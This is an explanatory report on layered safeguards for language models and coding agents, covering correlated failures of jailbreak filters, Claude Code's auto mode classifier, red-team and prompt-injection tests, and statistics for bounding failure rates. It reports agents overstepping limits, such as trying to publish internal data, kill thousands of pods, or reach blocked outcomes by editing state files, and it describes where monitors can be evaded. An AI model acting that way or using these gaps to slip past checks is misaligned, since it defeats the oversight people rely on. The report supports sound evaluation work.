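- If an attacker attacks each layer separately, do the same harmful requests succeed?
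- If two layers see the same prompt, do they both miss it?
- How often does an attacker who targets the whole stack succeed?

Two layers can be vulnerable on all the same requests without missing any of the same prompts. For example, an attacker might find one wording of a request that gets past layer A and another that gets past layer B. If B catches the first wording and A catches the second, neither gets through the stack. An attacker who targets both layers together might still find a third wording that passes both. Layers can also change the text or the model's response before the next layer sees it, so tests of separate layers may not predict how the full stack behaves.

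Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three using 100 harmful requests and automated attacks that accounted for each layer. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They surrounded it with two filters for unusual text, a separate safety classifier, an instruction encouraging refusal, and a layer that takes a vote over the model's responses to altered copies of the prompt. The last two layers were probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

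#### The same requests

With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. Because the attack involves chance, separate runs did not succeed on exactly the same requests. The correlation between runs averaged 0.620, and the overlap between two layers is meaningful only if their correlation exceeds this baseline. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the safety classifier, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates used to calculate it.

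Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of layers whose shared failures clearly exceeded the agreement between two attacks on an unprotected model. They stress that this does not make the layers independent. Much of the overlap came from how difficult the requests were. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. This measure of difficulty avoids Yang's problem because it doesn't depend on any safeguard, but it captures how readily the model complies rather than how hard a request is to detect.

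#### The same prompt

A further test of every layer on the same 800 attack prompts showed why the correlations were so close to the baseline. One text filter and one probe blocked none of the prompts, the other filter blocked seven, and the other probe blocked 30, while the safety classifier blocked 786. The two layers that blocked nothing had a correlation of 1.000 with each other and with having no safeguard.

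If two layers rarely block anything, their results will resemble two runs against an unprotected model, however the layers are designed. The main negative result therefore shows only that several safeguards did almost nothing against this attack. The experiment can't show whether two effective layers of different kinds would miss the same cases. The safety classifier was effective, but it missed too few cases to compare with the other layers' misses.

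#### The assembled stack

Attacks on all seven layers together succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for the safety classifier alone, a difference too small to mean much. Without the classifier, the other six layers together let through 57.3%, while the best of the six let through 64.7% on its own. Attacks on each layer separately had suggested that the six would do better together, because all six failed on only 47.3% of requests.

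Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this shortfall to interactions between the layers, but chance in the attack could produce a similar one. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.620, the joint-miss formula implies that both succeed on about 67%. This gap of seven percentage points arises without any layers, and it is about the size of the seven- to nine-point gaps they found for pairs of layers.

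The evidence that the layers interact is stronger for false alarms, because harmless prompts involve no attack. When each of the seven layers was tested separately, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts under at least one of them. With all seven layers together, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single layer.

A second kind of attack changed the ranking of the layers. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request and did worse against every layer except the safety classifier, where it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original attack. A second target, Llama-2-7b-chat, refuses more readily, and the original attack succeeded against it only about 15% of the time without safeguards. With so few successes, the baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. The comparison between pairs needs safeguards and a target that fail fairly often,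 so it would be hard to repeat on a strong modern system.

### Different mechanisms and different information

In Yang's data, combining two different mechanisms, a rule layer and a judge, reduced misses almost as much as if the two failed independently. But all three collections in that data came from the project behind the rule layer, and the benefit was smaller on 558 risky pieces of code from another team. On a scale where 0 means that two layers' misses overlap completely and 1 means that they are independent, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's main data and 0.43 to 0.49 on the outside cases. Pairs of judges scored no more than 0.33 on either. These figures count referrals as misses. Adding a different mechanism still helped on the outside cases, but every layer missed most of them, so the stack was far from safe.

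The benefit of adding a rule layer may vanish against an attacker who knows the rules. Yang accepts that such an attacker could write an action that matches none of the patterns. The joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus would then rise from 1.3% to Opus's own 10.5%, even if the attacker did nothing to fool Opus. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar weakness in one of their text filters, which blocked all 100 prompts from one attack and none of the 100 from another. The age of their target models matters little here, because the filter blocked the same numbers with both. Yang's judges are much newer, but Yang did not test them against an adaptive attacker.

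Yang also says the correlations between judges are similar to the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The current version weakens that comparison because its baseline of 0.620 involves no safeguards.

There is less evidence on giving layers different information. Yang's layers all read much the same text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language models that read the conversation, and the combination worked better than either part, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. This suggests that they make different errors, although a count of shared misses would be more direct evidence. Access to a model's activations is also not enough by itself to stop attacks. The better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts adapted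 to evade it.

Yang's work also hints that the information available to a judge affects what it misses. When the DeepSeek judge could read the human-written descriptions, its misses in the cloud collection fell from five to none out of 87, while its miss rate in the other collection barely changed. The descriptions partly gave away the answers, so developers should not expect this gain in a real stack. Still, both runs used the same model and differed only in what it could read.

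## How much harm have classifier layers prevented in practice?

Yang measured layers on prepared test cases, as did Alotaibi and Ahmed. Auto mode, the stack that checks Claude Code's tool calls, is in everyday use. Anthropic, outside testers and independent researchers have measured it since March 2026. Calculating the harm it prevents would require knowing how often the agent attempts something harmful, how many of those attempts the classifier stops, and how many a user would have stopped anyway. Most published figures cover only the share of attempts that the classifier stops.

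Without auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each command or file change. In March, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure was 97% by August, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode's classifier might replace careful review, habitual approval or no review at all, so its benefit depends on which one it replaces. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions extend this to every plan.

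### Which actions reach the classifier

Many actions run without the classifier examining them. A built-in allowlist covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and users can add rules that always allow, block or ask about particular actions. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one permitting any Python command. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

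Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts them because developers can review them through version control and because checking each one would slow routine coding. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists an exception for protected paths, which hold the repository's state and Claude Code's own configuration. The classifier examines the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

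The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the results because they could contain an outsider's instructions. Restoring both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for. The user's messages strongly influence the classifier, and *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the instruction came from the user's own input.

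A separate scan, which Anthropic calls a probe, also checks what the agent reads for prompt injections. To succeed, an injection has to steer the agent despite the probe and then get it to make a tool call that the classifier accepts as what the user wanted. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one, because the classifier never reads the injected text. The two layers plausibly benefit from using different information, but Anthropic's account doesn't include how many injections got past both.

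### What the second stage trades away

The classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower pass, and blocks only when both flag (an all-flag rule). The stages use the same model and input, and differ only in their final instruction, which tells the first stage to lean towards blocking. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through.

Besides the two sets of real actions, Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic attempts to send data outside, and the same trade appeared there:

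| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. These rates imply that the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic attempts that the first stage had caught.

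Over a session with 200 harmless classifier calls, the first stage alone would raise 17 false alarms on average, while both stages together would raise fewer than one. After each block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. With the first stage alone, long sessions would often reach that limit even when the agent had done nothing wrong.

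The 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to nine misses among 52 actions, and even if those actions were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that someone then refused or flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent.

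Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action. How the classifier compares with manual review depends on how carefully people review actions in practice.

### What a human reviewer adds

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

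Anthropic also published the disagreements. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Under an any-flag rule, adding the tester would reduce the classifier's misses from 116 to 110. If their errors were independent, the tester would have refused 13.6% of those 116 commands, leaving about 100. The correlation between their misses is only 0.09, but with miss rates this far apart, it could not have exceeded 0.14.

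The shared misses reduce what the tester adds, but most of the problem is that the tester is a weak second layer. Even if its misses had been fully independent of the classifier's, it would have caught only 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. A reviewer who independently refused half of the dangerous commands would have caught 58. Adding the classifier to the tester would cut the tester's misses from 910 to 110.

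The testers also became less reliable as a session went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People might do better if Claude Code asked them less often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence, since people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

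The study supports the claim that the classifier beats people who approve commands out of habit. It doesn't compare the classifier with someone guarding their own production database, because the testers had none of their own code at stake. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have stopped. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the 89% may not apply to actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

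### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

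Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the comparison is reliable only if the pipeline selects sessions the same way in both modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline caught all 63 in each mode but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages of flagged sessions with such harm would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. This could happen if, for instance, a blocked attempt made the pipeline more likely to flag a session.

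People also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make the comparison overstate the classifier's effect. But auto mode lets the agent work for longer, so each session may contain more opportunities for harm, and a per-session comparison would then understate the effect. Randomly assigning users to a mode and grading a random sample of sessions from each would resolve most of this uncertainty.

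Anthropic also describes three cases from inside the company in which the classifier stopped an action:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
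- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

These cases are the most direct published evidence of harm prevented. But a list of successes has no denominator and can't include the actions the classifier missed.

The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, because some blocks may be false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a block since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the March false-alarm rate of 0.4% held at Gusto and errors were independent, a session with 26 harmless calls to the classifier would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to learn how many blocks prevented harm.

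### Attacks by outside testers

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

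The improvement carried over to the withheld attacks, which Anthropic could not have tuned for, so this is better evidence than a retest on known attacks. The improvement also fits the hint in Yang's data that judges miss less when they have more information. As Anthropic notes, the 7% applies to attacks designed to find the classifier's failures, not to ordinary use.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. In real use, the attacks would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The repetition of each scenario complicates any statistical estimate of how low the failure rate is.

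The result is even weaker evidence about the classifier itself, because the attacks almost never worked without it. With permission checks off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test therefore couldn't measure how well auto mode's probe and classifier stop injections, though they may be excellent at it.

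The same evaluation does show a layer making a large difference for a different agent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's programming agent Codex, succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) in Full Access mode and 42 of 720 (5.83%) in Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode. Auto-review was thus associated with a 69% reduction. Codex with its extra layer still did worse than Claude without one, and nearly all of Claude's measured protection came from the model's own resistance.

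The comparison between companies needs some care because Anthropic commissioned and published it, and it left out the safeguards built into both companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any of the models reported.

An adaptive adversary might therefore do much better. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher reported in late August attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five, though the samples were too small to give a general success rate.

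Simple rule layers can also improve an error-prone agent, although that is different from preventing unauthorised actions. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) added three rule-based checks on proposed tool calls, covering invalid arguments, skipped steps and irrelevant calls. The checks corrected 19.9% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. When a call failed a check, the agent received an explanation and could try again, so some of the benefit came from helping the agent finish its task.

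### The independent stress test

The least favourable figures for auto mode come from researchers outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact permission was not. The prompts covered four routine tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The prompts varied in how precisely the user named the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment was.

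The agent carried out 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of all the actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. This was most common in the build-file tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions.

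Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts. Combining them with the published rates separates the actions that the classifier examined from those that skipped it:

| | Unauthorised: blocked | Unauthorised: allowed | Acceptable: blocked | Acceptable: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
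| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The exemption for project files accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. Even if the classifier had examined those 51 actions and caught them at the same rate as the others, the overall miss rate would have fallen only to about 70%.

The classifier also essentially failed to distinguish unauthorised actions from acceptable ones on this test. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32% of the acceptable ones. Its verdicts did vary with how dangerous an action looked. According to Machine Heart, the miss rate fell from 94.4% for the narrowest actions to 77.6% for the broadest, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

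These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues note. Anthropic's 52 actions had already struck someone as going too far, at the time or afterwards. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets close together so that recognising danger would not be enough. They also counted every action that changed something, whereas Anthropic's figures describe the classifier's own decisions. Counting only the actions the classifier examined still gives a miss rate of 70.3%, so most of the gap comes from the difficulty of the cases.

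The stress test covers four kinds of task and one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks. The 81% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of unauthorised actions that auto mode misses in ordinary work. Since April, Anthropic has made Sonnet 5 the classifier's default model and added rules against, for example, changes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named. But the exemption remained in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested.

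### Is auto mode a security boundary?

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". The classifier decides whether a command may run, while an isolation boundary, such as a virtual machine, limits what a running command can reach. Anthropic recommends adding isolation when auto mode runs unattended, and requires it when users turn permission checks off.

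Anthropic also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

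In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic calls the classifier's "hard deny" rules "unconditional security boundaries". Neither the user's request nor any exception can override them. But they are written in ordinary language, which the classifier has to interpret, so they work only if it recognises that an action falls under them. For actions that must never run, the guide recommends separate deny rules that match the proposed tool call and block it before the classifier runs.

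Rules that run before the classifier can also weaken the stack. A narrow allow rule may approve a command with a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee, and the classifier then never examines it. Users can prevent this with a setting that suspends their allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on, but commands that would have run immediately must then wait for the classifier to check them.

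## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

In the prompt-injection test of auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. This result limits how high the true success rate could be, since a rate of 5% would almost certainly have produced some successes. The rate could still be above zero, because 720 attempts may not include a rare success.

### The bound after a clean test

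Count each successful attack as a failure of the stack, and suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

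*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 720 attempts, the bound is 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean.

The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If each scenario either always works or never does, the test has only 72 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.42% to 4.1%. Over 10,000 similar attacks, those rates would mean about 42 and 410 successes.

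The right figure probably lies between these extremes. Kohli's formula for effective votes gives a rough estimate for repeated attempts. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, ten runs of a scenario count as 1.8 independent ones, so the whole test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts and the bound is about 2.3%. A test with no failures can't reveal this correlation, because every result is the same. The 137 successful attacks on Codex could give a hint, since clustering in a few scenarios would suggest a higher correlation.

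The classifier missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. That interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so halving its width takes four times as many. Narrowing it to two percentage points on either side would take about 1,400 cases.

### Rates too low to test

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure. About 300 are needed for a rate of at most 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 3 million for one in a million. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs nearly 60% more trials to make the same claim.

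Software engineers faced an extreme version of this problem around 1990, when some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this requirement prompted their work. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

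Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish such rates. They found that reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix faults, also needed too much testing. A developer who patched a classifier after every round of attacks and extrapolated from its falling miss rate would be relying on the same kind of model.

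Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that dependability requirements often exceed what engineers can demonstrate, even where a system may meet them. Combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raised the level of dependability engineers could support, but not by enough. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the scientifically justified levels "relatively modest".

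According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Few developers of AI classifiers promise a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. But a product that faces a million injection attempts a year will average at least one successful attack unless fewer than one in a million attempts succeeds. Demonstrating a rate that low takes 3 million trials with no successful attack.

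### Multiplying the rates of separately tested layers

Redundancy seems to reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. Suppose two layers are each tested on 3,000 bad cases and miss none. Each then has a miss rate below about 0.1%, and if their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is below about one in a million. Demonstrating that joint rate by testing the two layers together would take 3 million trials instead of 6,000.

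This works only if the errors are independent. If the layers share every miss, the joint miss rate could be as high as 0.1%. A clean result from running both layers on the same 3,000 cases would again bound the joint rate only at 0.1%. To show that the layers share fewer than one miss in a million cases, the developer needs about 3 million cases, as many as a direct test of the stack would take.

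In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming that redundant versions fail independently at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Two layers may well have a joint miss rate of one in a million, but their separate test results can't establish it.

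### The Wuppertal study

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, worked out the numbers for self-driving cars. The three researchers, from the University of Wuppertal, estimated how many labelled video frames it would take to show directly that a car's vision system meets a safety target stricter than human driving in Germany. They calculated a low and a high total:

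| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metres driven per fatal accident | 250 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Metres driven per labelled frame | 10 | 1 |
| Multiplier for statistical confidence | 3 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Required improvement over human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the acceptable risk allotted to vision | One half | One tenth |
| Frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

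Labelling the lower number of frames would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. Several of the inputs are assumptions based on little data, which helps explain why the totals differ by a factor of about 15,000, but even the lower total is too expensive to label.

Now suppose the car has two vision networks, and either can detect another road user on its own. If their errors are independent, the low estimate falls to 52 million frames. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.01, it falls only to about 37 billion. This is because the joint-miss formula is approximately ρ*p* + *p*² for a small failure rate *p*, so the second network can't reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

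To get the full benefit, the developer would have to show that the correlation ρ is no larger than about *p*. Even if the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured in *N* cases will typically differ from zero by about 1/√*N*. Getting this error below *p* takes more than 1/*p*² cases. But *p*² is the joint failure rate the developer wants to demonstrate, so testing the pair directly would take about as many cases.

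Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of small networks that recognised handwritten letters or objects in photographs. Even when two networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, the correlation was close to 0.60. At that correlation, a second network eliminates at most 40% of the first one's failures. Changing the training data reduced the correlation most, while changing the architecture or starting weights made little difference.

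They then trained pairs of letter-recognition networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. The combined answer was most accurate at a correlation of around 0.5, where the penalty raised its accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. Showing each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit reduced correlation more efficiently, but not enough to allow the smaller test.

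These were simple networks on toy problems, so 0.60 is not an estimate for modern safety classifiers. But Kohli's average of 0.39 for language models is also far above 0.01, and even 0.01 was too high for the test to be practical.

### Conformal calibration

So far the tests have measured a classifier with a fixed threshold. Conformal calibration works in the other direction: the developer chooses a target miss rate and uses labelled violations to find a threshold that meets it on average. It has three steps:

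1. Collect *n* violations and have the judge score each one, with higher scores for more suspicious actions.
2. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target miss rate and round down to get a whole number *k*.
3. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at least that much.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new violation is exchangeable with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%, however good or bad the judge is.

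A bad judge causes more false alarms. It gives some violations very low scores, so the threshold has to be set so low that it also blocks many acceptable actions. Ray calibrated several sizes of one model on 60 tool calls. At a target of 10%, the 7-billion-parameter version blocked 3% of acceptable actions, the 3-billion version 58%, and the half-billion version all of them.

If *k* rounds down to zero, the method blocks everything. This happened to Ray's 23 judges at the 5% target, which requires at least 19 violations. Ray also tried higher targets, testing 92 combinations of judge and target in all. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them, and the data supported a miss rate at or below the target in 26. In the other 42, the observed rate met the target, but the margin of error was too large to confirm it. For example, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of violations at a 20% target, but the upper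 limit on its miss rate was 26.4%.

Long tasks need more data. Suppose an agent takes up to 20 actions and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any miss during the task. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances for each action, so Ray's basic method divides the 5% by 20, giving a target of 0.25% per action. Meeting that target requires at least 399 violations. Calibrating on whole tasks can work with as few as 19, but future tasks must then resemble the sampled ones from start to finish.

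Even with enough data, the developer may get a threshold that misses too many violations, because the guarantee holds only on average across samples. With 99 violations and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of possible samples, assuming no tied scores. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer has to use the second-lowest score and accept more false alarms.

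### When an attacker chooses the cases

The 3/*n* bound and conformal calibration both assume that future cases resemble the sample, and an adaptive adversary breaks that assumption. If one wording in a million gets through, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Ray extends the calibration guarantee to an attacker who can alter what the judge reads, within a fixed limit, but not the action itself. Let δ be the target for the whole task and *H* the number of actions. If the attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the chance of a miss during the task is at most

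δ + *H*η

For a task with 20 actions and a 5% target, an η of two percentage points raises the bound from 5% to 45%.

The developer can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only with a proven upper limit on η. Testing a set of attacks can't provide one, because an untested attack might work better. Ray's test gives some idea of how large η can be. One fixed alteration, at one fixed threshold, raised the miss rates of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The share of violations that Gemma-2-9B missed rose from 23% to 80%. Even a 20-point increase makes the bound useless for tasks of five or more actions.

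Two Claude models missed fewer violations after the alteration, but there were only 35 violations, so the difference could be chance. It is also weak evidence of how the models would do against an attack designed for them.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Blocking can also make old data unrepresentative, even without an attacker. Two agents might behave identically until a gate blocks something, after which one gives up and the other proposes a different violation. Records made without a gate can't distinguish the two, but the second agent needs a gate that can also catch the next violation. Ray proves that such records, even with the judge's scores, are not enough to determine how many acceptable actions a gate must block to prevent every violation.

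Ray also tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to steer an agent. In 949 runs without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a strict gate, only four did, but the gate blocked 78% of all tool calls and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a second experiment, Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without each gate:

| | Attacks that worked only without the gate | Attacks that worked only with the gate |
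|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter gate | 29 | 22 |

Chance could explain some of the attacks that worked only with a gate, which Ray takes as proof that blocking changed the agent's later actions. Even without a gate, the number of successful attacks on these 389 tasks varied, from 45 in the first experiment to 38 in the second. Comparing two runs without a gate would show how many attacks succeed in only one run by chance.

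*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence, most of it indirect. In the study, a model predicted the consequences of each proposed action. In one setting, the agent could ask for a prediction but didn't have to follow it. In digital workflows, agents changed their next proposal after about 88% to 95% of these predictions, but at most 20% of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. So feedback often changes what an agent proposes, at least when the feedback is advisory.

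In another setting, a gate used the predictions to block actions, and the agent had to revise any blocked action. The gate raised the safety scores of all four agents in digital workflows, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. These results don't show how blocking alone affects later proposals, because prediction errors and unfinished tasks also affect the results.

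In one of their recorded runs, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and advised switching the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predicted risk was now 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it, and the run failed its safety check. A test that recorded only the first proposal would have counted this run as a success for the gate.

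A high safety score can also mean that the agent did very little. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, one agent scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for task completion.

A developer can account for feedback by freezing the gate's settings and then testing the agent with the gate switched on. If *n* independent tasks produce no unsafe action, the 3/*n* bound applies to that combination of agent and gate. If the developer later changes the threshold, they need new runs.

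### Operating records, prior knowledge and extrapolation

Real use supplies far more cases than a test can. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, judged that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate that software is very dependable before it goes into operation. If a million independent real actions cause no harm, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of three per million on the rate of harm.

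This bound covers the agent and its safeguards together. It is much weaker evidence about the classifier alone, because most of the agent's actions are harmless. If the agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions, a million actions include about 100 harmful attempts, so finding no harm bounds the classifier's miss rate only at about 3%. The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful action. If they notice only half, finding none in a million bounds the rate at six per million instead of three. An update to the model or its rules can make the earlier record less relevant, and a strict assessment would start the count again from zero.

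A run of clean trials also supports predictions for only about the same number of future trials. Suppose that before any trials, every failure rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The probability that another *n* trials will all be clean is therefore only about 50%.

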